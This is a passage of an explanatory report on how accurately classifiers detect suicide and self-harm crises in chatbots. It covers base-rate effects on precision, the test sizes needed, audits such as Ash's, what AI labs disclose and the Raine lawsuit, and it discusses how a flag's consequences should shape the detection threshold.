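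Strong models made overlapping mistakes in Byun and colleagues' results. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each gave exactly the right set of labels for 78% to 82% of the posts. A majority vote of the three was right 84.5% of the time, but it would have been right about 90% of the time if their mistakes had been independent.

The test also provides little evidence of whether the gate can dismiss past events. The counts imply 186 harmless posts, the same number that the clinicians had marked as no crisis of any kind, so posts about past self-harm must have been left out or counted as true cases. Both test sets consist of single messages or posts, so these figures measure only the gate, not the use of context.

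### Results on whole conversations

To test the system with conversation context, Areias and colleagues had a language model play 200 patients whose stories came from CRADLE Bench posts. The patients talked to GPT-5-chat and to Qwen3.5-27B, an open model from Alibaba, with and without the safety system. Five outside psychologists labelled the conversations without knowing which were which. A conversation counted as risky if any psychologist saw a risk in any message.

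The complete system detected 91% of the self-harm conversations. It flagged 15% of the safe conversations, all for harm to others and none for self-harm. Its recall was no lower in longer conversations, although only 47 had 19 turns or more.

The system did much worse on single messages, flagging only 56% of those that at least one psychologist had labelled as self-harm. To recognise a risky conversation, it needs to catch only one of several risky messages, and that may be a late one. On average it first flagged a risk 1.9 turns after the psychologists did, though in at least half of the conversations it was no later than they were. Part of the gap comes from counting a message as risky even if only one psychologist labelled it that way. When the psychologists disagreed about where the risk began, they also differed by about two turns.

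With the system switched on, the estimated share of conversations with an appropriate response to the risk rose from 63% to 88% for GPT-5-chat and from 28% to 88% for Qwen3.5-27B. The instructions in the third step probably account for much of this improvement, because a chatbot can notice a risk and still respond too weakly. The study didn't test the classifier and protocol without the gate, so it can't show what the gate contributes in conversation.

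### Models that read a written policy

A gate of this kind depends on a language model applying written rules correctly. In the MindGuard comparison, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard did this tolerably well and the smaller one very badly, with a false-positive rate of 82% at 90% recall. The scoring method, which used the probability of the word "unsafe" in the model's answer, may explain some of that. Once a model has reasoned its way to a verdict, that probability tends to be close to 0 or 1. If more than a tenth of the risky messages score near 0, reaching 90% recall requires a threshold so low that it also flags many safe messages.

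In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of applying a set of rules that two trainee clinical psychologists had settled. In one, Llama 3.3 70B read the rules and gave a verdict. In the other, the same model only answered factual questions about the conversation, and ordinary software applied the rules to its answers.

The model that read the rules raised fewer false crisis alarms, 28.4% compared with 48.1%, which is consistent with 23 and 39 of 81 messages. But it did poorly on a simpler rule, that a reply to someone in crisis must mention a crisis service. It called for a mention in 55 of the 65 replies that already had one. When the researchers asked the same model directly whether those 55 replies mentioned a crisis service, it answered yes for 54. It also gave the same verdicts in three repeated runs, so repeating the check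 wouldn't have exposed the mistake.

The software's false alarm rate may be higher because it assumed the more dangerous answer whenever the model couldn't determine a fact. After the rules and questions were revised, the software would have blocked replies to 16% of borderline harmless prompts, up from 6%, mostly because the reworded questions produced more unusable or uncertain answers. Asking the user to clarify, as the Sword Health protocol does, avoids having to guess but adds a turn to the conversation.

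### In-house tests and simulated patients

All nine people behind MindGuard work for Sword Health, as do nine of the ten behind the later study, and the tenth received a fee from the company. Most of the people behind Verily's filter likewise worked for Verily. Sword Health has at least published its test conversations, so others can check the results. Some of MindGuard's lead must come from its training on 5,812 messages labelled using Sword Health's definitions, whereas the competing models were given those definitions in a prompt.

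The simulated patients are a more serious problem, because synthetic test cases can make a classifier look more accurate than it is. *Mila's Suicide Prevention Guardrail*, an announcement from ROOST, a group that supports open-source safety tools, reports that the guardrail had an F1 of 0.99 on 1,200 synthetic examples it hadn't seen in training. Its recall was about 0.89 on a smaller set of indirect and coded cases that people had written.

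The problem is worse still when one model fills several roles. In a further test of MindGuard, simulated patients brought up a crisis partway through a conversation. GLM-4.6 carried on as normal in 25.1% of these conversations without a classifier, 7.6% with the smaller MindGuard model, and about 14% with the larger gpt-oss-safeguard. But GLM-4.6 also judged whether responses were adequate, and it had labelled MindGuard's training data. In the later study, GPT-5-chat turned the Reddit posts into patients' stories, served as the gate and was one of the two chatbots. A real person in crisis may be vaguer or more guarded than any of these simulated patients, and both the classifier and the gate could miss them for the same reason.

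### Delay and lost cases

Farinhas and colleagues consider large reasoning models too slow to check every message in a live conversation. A gate avoids most of that delay because it runs only on flagged messages. If it took two seconds and the classifier flagged one message in ten, the average delay would be 0.2 seconds, but everyone whose crisis the classifier detected would wait the full two seconds. A classifier that only triggers a banner, like the one Stamatis and colleagues describe in Ash, doesn't need to delay the reply.

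The gate may also return no result. Google's service refused to process 14 of the 600 CRADLE Bench posts because its own filter classified them as prohibited content. A developer who builds a gate on such a service has to decide how to handle those messages, and treating a refusal as "safe" would miss some of the most explicit ones.

The gate dismissed about three of 271 true cases on the two sets of single messages, fewer than the worked example assumes. The classifier had already missed about 34 before the gate ran. On these figures, a developer would catch more true cases by lowering the classifier's threshold than by making the gate more lenient, as long as the gate can dismiss the extra false alarms. It probably could on Aegis, but it would let most of them through on posts like those in CRADLE Bench.

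## How many alarms are false in a live chatbot, where crises are rare?

Most alarms are false unless the classifier almost never flags a harmless message. In the 1,000-message example, where 5% of messages were crisis messages, the classifier found 80% of them and wrongly flagged 2.1% of the others, for a precision of 67%. In a chatbot where only 0.1% of messages are crisis messages, the same classifier's precision falls to about 3.7%, so about 26 of every 27 flags are false.

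### How prevalence changes precision

As a share of all messages, correct flags equal recall × prevalence. False alarms equal the false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence), because only the remaining messages can produce them. Precision is the correct flags divided by all flags:

precision = (recall × prevalence) / (recall × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

Suppose 1,000 of every million messages a chatbot receives are crisis messages. The example classifier flags 800 of them, but also about 21,000 of the other 999,000 messages. The table shows the same calculation for other prevalences.

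| Prevalence | Correct flags per million messages | False alarms per million messages | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40,000 | 20,000 | 67% |
| 1% | 8,000 | 20,842 | 28% |
| 0.1% | 800 | 21,032 | 3.7% |
| 0.05% | 400 | 21,042 | 1.9% |

As crises become rarer, a classifier makes fewer correct flags but almost as many false alarms. Better recall therefore raises precision only slightly. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a classifier that found every crisis message would still have a precision of only 4.5%. Cutting the false-positive rate to a tenth instead would raise precision to about 28%.

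For half of the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate must be about recall × prevalence. At 80% recall and 0.1% prevalence, that is 0.08%, or one false alarm in 1,250 harmless messages.

### How common crises are in live chatbots

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives two estimates for ChatGPT, which use different units and definitions. The audit of the chatbot Ash, in which clinicians labeled 600 random conversations, provides a third figure.

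| Service | Unit | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Users active in a given week | Conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% |
| ChatGPT | Messages | Explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent | 0.05% |
| Ash | Conversations | Suicidal thoughts or self-injury, confirmed by clinicians | 1.0% |

OpenAI's user estimate uses the narrower definition, which excludes both implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without planning or intent. It is still the larger of the company's two figures because a single message is enough to count a user, and most of that user's other messages may be harmless. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* calculates that if ChatGPT has 900 million weekly users, 0.15% is 1.35 million people.

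A false-positive rate per message can't be combined directly with a prevalence per user. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless messages and a typical user sends 100 messages a week. If the errors are independent, 9.5% of harmless users get at least one false alarm that week. Among a million users, that is about 95,000 people, compared with 1,500 who show suicidal planning or intent. Even if the classifier found all 1,500, they would make up fewer than 2% of the people it flagged.

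OpenAI's estimates also depend on imperfect detection. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change the figures considerably, and acknowledges in a footnote that its system must tolerate some false positives to reach useful recall. It doesn't state the system's precision or recall, or whether it corrected the estimates for errors. The correction could be large. If a system with 80% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate flagged 0.15% of users, the true share would be about 0.06%.

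### Verily's projections

Nelson and colleagues compared three systems and used each one's recall and specificity on their two test sets to project its precision at prevalences from 0.5% to 5%. The lowest of these prevalences is ten times OpenAI's estimate for messages, so the table also has a column for 0.05%, calculated from the same rates.

| System | Test set | Precision at 0.05% (calculated) | Precision at 0.5% | Precision at 5% |
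|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Synthetic | 0.173 | 0.678 | 0.957 |
| OpenAI | Aegis | 0.004 | 0.042 | 0.315 |
| Verily | Synthetic | 0.058 | 0.383 | 0.867 |
| Verily | Aegis | 0.003 | 0.034 | 0.268 |
| NVIDIA | Synthetic | 0.002 | 0.015 | 0.141 |
| NVIDIA | Aegis | 0.004 | 0.038 | 0.295 |

At a prevalence of 0.5%, about two thirds of OpenAI's flags would be correct with the rates from the synthetic set, but only about 1 in 24 with the rates from the Aegis set. The difference comes from the false-positive rate, which was 0.1% on the synthetic set's routine messages to a health service and 10% on the Aegis messages, which came from a dataset about suicide and self-harm.

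Live traffic probably lies between the two, because most messages to a chatbot have nothing to do with death and a few are about grief, fiction or a friend in danger. Suppose 1% of harmless messages resembled those in the Aegis set and the rest resembled Verily's routine ones. OpenAI's false-positive rate would then be about 0.2%, and nearly half of its false alarms would come from that 1%. A developer therefore needs to know both how common these difficult messages are and how often the classifier gets them wrong.

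Verily's filter can be a better choice than OpenAI's model despite its lower precision, because it misses far fewer crisis messages. At the rates measured on the synthetic set, if 5,000 of a million messages (0.5%) were crisis messages, OpenAI's model would find 2,095 of them and raise about 1,000 false alarms. Verily's filter would find 4,950 and raise about 8,000 false alarms. Most developers would accept those fewer than three additional false alarms for each additional crisis message found if a flag only displayed a helpline.

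Nelson and colleagues recommend their filter for screening, with people checking its alerts.

### How many harmless messages a test needs

The precision estimate of 0.678 for OpenAI's model has a 95% confidence interval from 0.301 to 0.954, so the synthetic set barely narrows down the model's precision. The model flagged one of the set's 900 harmless messages.

The two ends of the interval correspond to false-positive rates of about 1 in 200 and 1 in 10,000. Both are compatible with one false alarm in 900. A classifier with a true rate of 1 in 200 would raise at most one false alarm on a set of that size about 6% of the time, and one with a true rate of 1 in 10,000 would raise at least one about 9% of the time. The projection appears to use a specificity of 0.999, and the unrounded rate of 1 in 900 would give a precision of 0.655 instead of 0.678.

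To show that a false-positive rate is below 0.1%, researchers need about 3,000 harmless messages with no false alarms. If the true rate is f, the chance of seeing no false alarms in n independent messages is (1 − f)ⁿ, which falls to 5% at about 3,000 messages when f is 0.1%. This follows the rule of three, which says that after n trials without an event, the upper 95% limit on its rate is about 3/n.

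If the classifier had raised no false alarms on Verily's 900 harmless messages, that would have shown only that its false alarm rate was below 0.33%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 4,700 harmless messages if the classifier raised one false alarm among them.

ChatGPT would need an even stricter test. At a prevalence of 0.05% and a recall of 80%, the false-positive rate must be about 0.04% for half of the flags to be correct. Showing a rate that low takes about 7,500 harmless messages with no false positives. Messages from the same conversation tend to share errors, so 7,500 messages from 100 users would provide less evidence than 7,500 independent ones.

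The messages also have to be a random sample of the traffic the classifier will run on. A company with a live chatbot can draw one easily, since nearly every message is harmless. Measuring recall this way is much harder, because at a prevalence of 0.05% a reviewer would have to read about 100,000 random messages to find 50 crisis messages. A company could therefore measure the classifier's false-positive rate on random traffic and its recall on a separate collection of crisis messages, then combine the two in the formula.

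### The audit of Ash

The audit of Ash is unusual because it tested a working classifier on real conversations. The classifier has two stages, a fast model tuned for recall and a slower language model that checks the fast model's flags. If the second stage confirms a risk, the app shows a banner with crisis resources and monitors the chatbot's replies more closely for up to five turns.

The conversations came from users who had agreed to share their data for research. Stamatis and colleagues compared the classifier with the judge, a language model that assessed each conversation four times. They also had clinicians review the conversations that only the judge had flagged.

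| | September 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations sampled | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Positive verdicts needed from the judge | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 |
| Also detected by the classifier | 300 | 156 |
| Reviewed by clinicians | 276 | 68 |
| Confirmed as missed by the classifier | 45 | 35 |
| Highest possible recall | 87% | 82% |

In September, clinicians confirmed suicidal thoughts or self-injury in 45 of the 276 conversations they reviewed. If all 300 of the classifier's detections were correct, it found 300 of the 345 cases among the conversations the judge had flagged, a recall of 87%. False alarms among the 300 would lower its recall, to 82% if only 200 were real cases, for example. The same calculation for December gives at most 156 of 191, or 82%. The judge's threshold had changed by then, so the lower figure doesn't mean that the classifier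 got worse.

The audit can't show the classifier's precision, because clinicians didn't review its 456 detections. The published precision of 54.5% belongs to the judge.

The random sample allows a rough estimate for the classifier. If 1% of all 20,000 conversations were real cases, there were about 200. The classifier missed 80 of these, so about 120 of the 456 conversations it flagged were real cases, which gives a precision of about 26% and a recall of about 60%. Six cases are far too few for a reliable estimate. At the top of the 95% confidence interval, where 2.2% of conversations are real cases, precision would be about 77% and recall about 81%. Even so, the calculation suggests that the 87% figure could be well above the true recall.

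One user the classifier missed had given Ash a private code in which shapes, symbols and colours stood for suicidal thoughts, scars and levels of danger. When the user later wrote only in this code, the classifier didn't flag the messages, but the conversational model decoded them and offered crisis resources.

The conversational model also made up for most of the classifier's other misses, giving crisis resources in 77 of the 80 cases. The other three involved self-injury without suicidal thoughts. In one of them, the chatbot calmed the user without mentioning a helpline, and the user later wrote that the urge to cut had gone away. Stamatis and colleagues described the three as edge cases in the first version of their paper, in January 2026, but count them as false negatives in the revised version.

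The paper's failure rates should be read with care because their denominators include many conversations that involved no risk. The three failures are 0.38% of the 800 conversations that the judge flagged. In the random sample of 600 conversations, no user at risk went without resources, and the rule of three puts the upper limit on failures at 0.50% of all conversations. But only six of the 600 involved a risk, and no failures in six is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 39% among users at risk.

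Four of the six people behind the audit work for Slingshot AI, and the company helped fund a fifth's research. They published the classifier's 80 misses, which counts in their favour. Still, nobody outside the project can check the labels, because the conversations are private.

### What the laboratories disclose

No large AI company appears to have published the precision or recall of the self-harm classifier in its live chatbot. In their disclosures, the companies mostly describe what happens after a detection.

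Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that OpenAI began sending some conversations with signs of acute distress to its reasoning models that year. The company considers these models more consistent in following safety guidelines. A false alarm in this system presumably means little more for the user than a slower or more cautious reply.

OpenAI's published numbers mostly measure the chatbot's replies. An automated evaluation of more than 1,000 conversations about self-harm and suicide rated 91% of the October 2025 model's responses as complying with OpenAI's guidelines, up from 77% for the previous version. The company chose cases likely to make the model fail, so the remaining 9% isn't an error rate for ordinary use. The 9% also doesn't show how often ChatGPT treats a harmless message as a crisis.

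OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduces safety summaries, short notes that carry earlier warning signs into later conversations for a limited time. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because a mistaken note could influence several conversations.

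OpenAI checked for side effects by comparing ordinary chats with and without the notes, and found no meaningful difference in what users preferred. That is reassuring about typical conversations, but a comparison of averages could easily miss an error that affects one user in a thousand.

The banner on Claude.ai may offer a digital safety plan as well as helplines, according to Anthropic. The safety plan is a short personal plan for getting through moments when thoughts of suicide or self-harm arise. Under a separate procedure in Anthropic's protocol, staff assess how specific and how imminent the risk is when a concern comes from a user report or a third party. These reports could reveal cases that the classifier missed, but only if somebody notices them.

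Saltz and Leibowicz found in early 2026 that AI labs were inconsistent in documenting how they detect risk and measure success. xAI's chatbot, Grok, shares crisis resources, but reportedly not reliably. Saltz and Leibowicz found no self-harm policy in the Chinese developer DeepSeek's terms of use, and they knew of no company that refers self-harm cases to the police. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was not referring such cases because it wanted to respect users' privacy.

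### What the Raine lawsuit alleges

A classifier can detect a risk without triggering any action. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died by suicide in 2025, allege that this happened in ChatGPT. Their *First Amended Complaint* against OpenAI claims product liability and negligence.

According to PPC Land's summary of the complaint, OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm content over about seven months, with 181 scoring above 50% and 23 above 90%. The complaint alleges that no safety protocol ended the conversations or directed Adam to human help. Fortune (2025) reports that the chatbot mentioned suicide 1,275 times, Adam mentioned it 213 times, and the chatbot only sometimes offered crisis resources. Tech Policy Press quotes the complaint's claim that the systems tracked the conversations in real time.

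If these counts are right, more than half of the flagged messages scored 50% or lower, so the threshold for a flag was below 50%. The television audit's estimate of a 0.38 threshold for an older OpenAI model is consistent with this, although the flags in the complaint may come from a different system. A threshold of 90% would have left 23 flags.

Repeated flags on one account can be strong evidence even when a single flag is weak. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a user who sent 3,000 harmless messages would receive three false flags on average, so hundreds would be very unlikely to occur by chance. They could still come from a novelist writing about suicide every day, which is a reason for a person to review the account before the company contacts anyone.

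Adam's parents argue that OpenAI could have stopped the conversations or sent them to human reviewers. They point out that it already blocks requests for copyrighted material, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. It told the court that the chatbot had directed Adam more than 100 times to seek help and that he had shown risk factors for years before using it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

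The two accounts are partly compatible, because a chatbot can recommend help repeatedly without any system acting on the moderation scores. The classifier's precision and recall can't be calculated from the counts, which don't include how many flags were correct or how many messages it should have flagged but missed.

*AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports on research that found chatbots are good at spotting distress but often don't refer users to resources.

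### How the consequence changes the threshold

The right threshold depends on how many unneeded actions a developer would accept to reach one more person in crisis. The next table applies the three thresholds from the 1,000-message example to a million messages with a prevalence of 0.05%. The last column compares each threshold with the stricter one above it, and the strict threshold with flagging nothing.

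| Threshold | Crisis messages found | Missed | False alarms | Precision | Extra false alarms per extra crisis message found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 190 | 310 | 1,052 | 15% | 5.5 |
| Middle | 400 | 100 | 21,042 | 1.9% | 95 |
| Lenient | 480 | 20 | 107,315 | 0.4% | 1,080 |

The lenient threshold suits a developer who would show 1,100 unneeded banners to reach one more person, although its precision is below 1%. The middle threshold suits a developer who would accept only 200. If the action is so intrusive that even five mistakes per person reached are too many, the classifier isn't good enough to act alone at any of the three thresholds.

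A crisis banner shown by mistake takes a moment of the user's attention, so a low threshold makes sense. False alarms do more harm if the same grieving user sees the banner in every conversation, or if people learn to ignore it. The benefit of a correct banner is also uncertain. NPR reports that ChatGPT recommended the US crisis line to Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who later died by suicide, but that it is unclear whether she ever contacted it. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that someone with intent to die needs a connection to a trained person. California's SB 243 also limits the developer's choice by requiring companion chatbots to offer a crisis referral to users who express suicidal ideation.

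Blocking a reply that explains a method of suicide could prevent a death, but a false alarm frustrates a student or writer by withholding a harmless one. Ending the conversation is riskier. Saltz and Leibowicz argue that cutting someone off during a crisis may harm them by effectively abandoning them. In that case, the flag is correct but the action makes things worse, so changing the threshold wouldn't fix the problem. A developer could instead withhold the dangerous details and keep the chatbot talking to the user.

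Human review of each flag takes time and exposes a private conversation to a stranger. If a review takes three minutes, the million messages in the table would require about 62 hours at the strict threshold, 1,070 at the middle one and 5,400 at the lenient one. In its audit, Slingshot AI's team raised the judge's threshold after September because there were more false positives than its clinicians could keep reviewing. The share of reviewed conversations that clinicians confirmed then rose from 16% to 51%. Reviewers who see almost nothing but false alarms may also start to overlook real cases, which Nelson and colleagues call alert fatigue.

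If a false alarm leads to a message to a parent or friend, it can reveal a private matter and damage the user's trust in both the chatbot and that person. In OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature, staff review the case before any notice is sent, and the notice gives only the general reason, without a transcript, according to Health Tech World's *ChatGPT adds mental health safety feature*. But before the reviewers decide, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify their contact, as OpenAI explains, so a classifier's false alarm can still frighten someone even if the reviewers dismiss it.

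These actions can share one classifier but use different thresholds. A score of 0.3 might be enough to show a banner and 0.7 enough to send the conversation to a reviewer, and only the reviewer could approve a message to a relative.

However, developers shouldn't read such scores as the chance of a crisis in live traffic. Suppose a classifier's scores are well calibrated on a test set that is half crisis messages. A message that scores 0.99 there has odds of 99 to 1 of being a crisis message. If only 0.05% of live messages are crisis messages, those odds fall by a factor of about 2,000, and the chance is only about 5%. If a chatbot contacted a relative whenever a message scored above 0.99, most of those alarms would then be false.

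Intrusive actions can also discourage users from disclosing suicidal thoughts. Many people hide these thoughts because they fear involuntary hospitalisation, and some minority groups face a higher risk of police violence during an emergency intervention, as Saltz and Leibowicz describe. If users expect a chatbot to report them, some will stop mentioning suicide, and the product could reach fewer people in danger even if the classifier's measured recall stayed the same.
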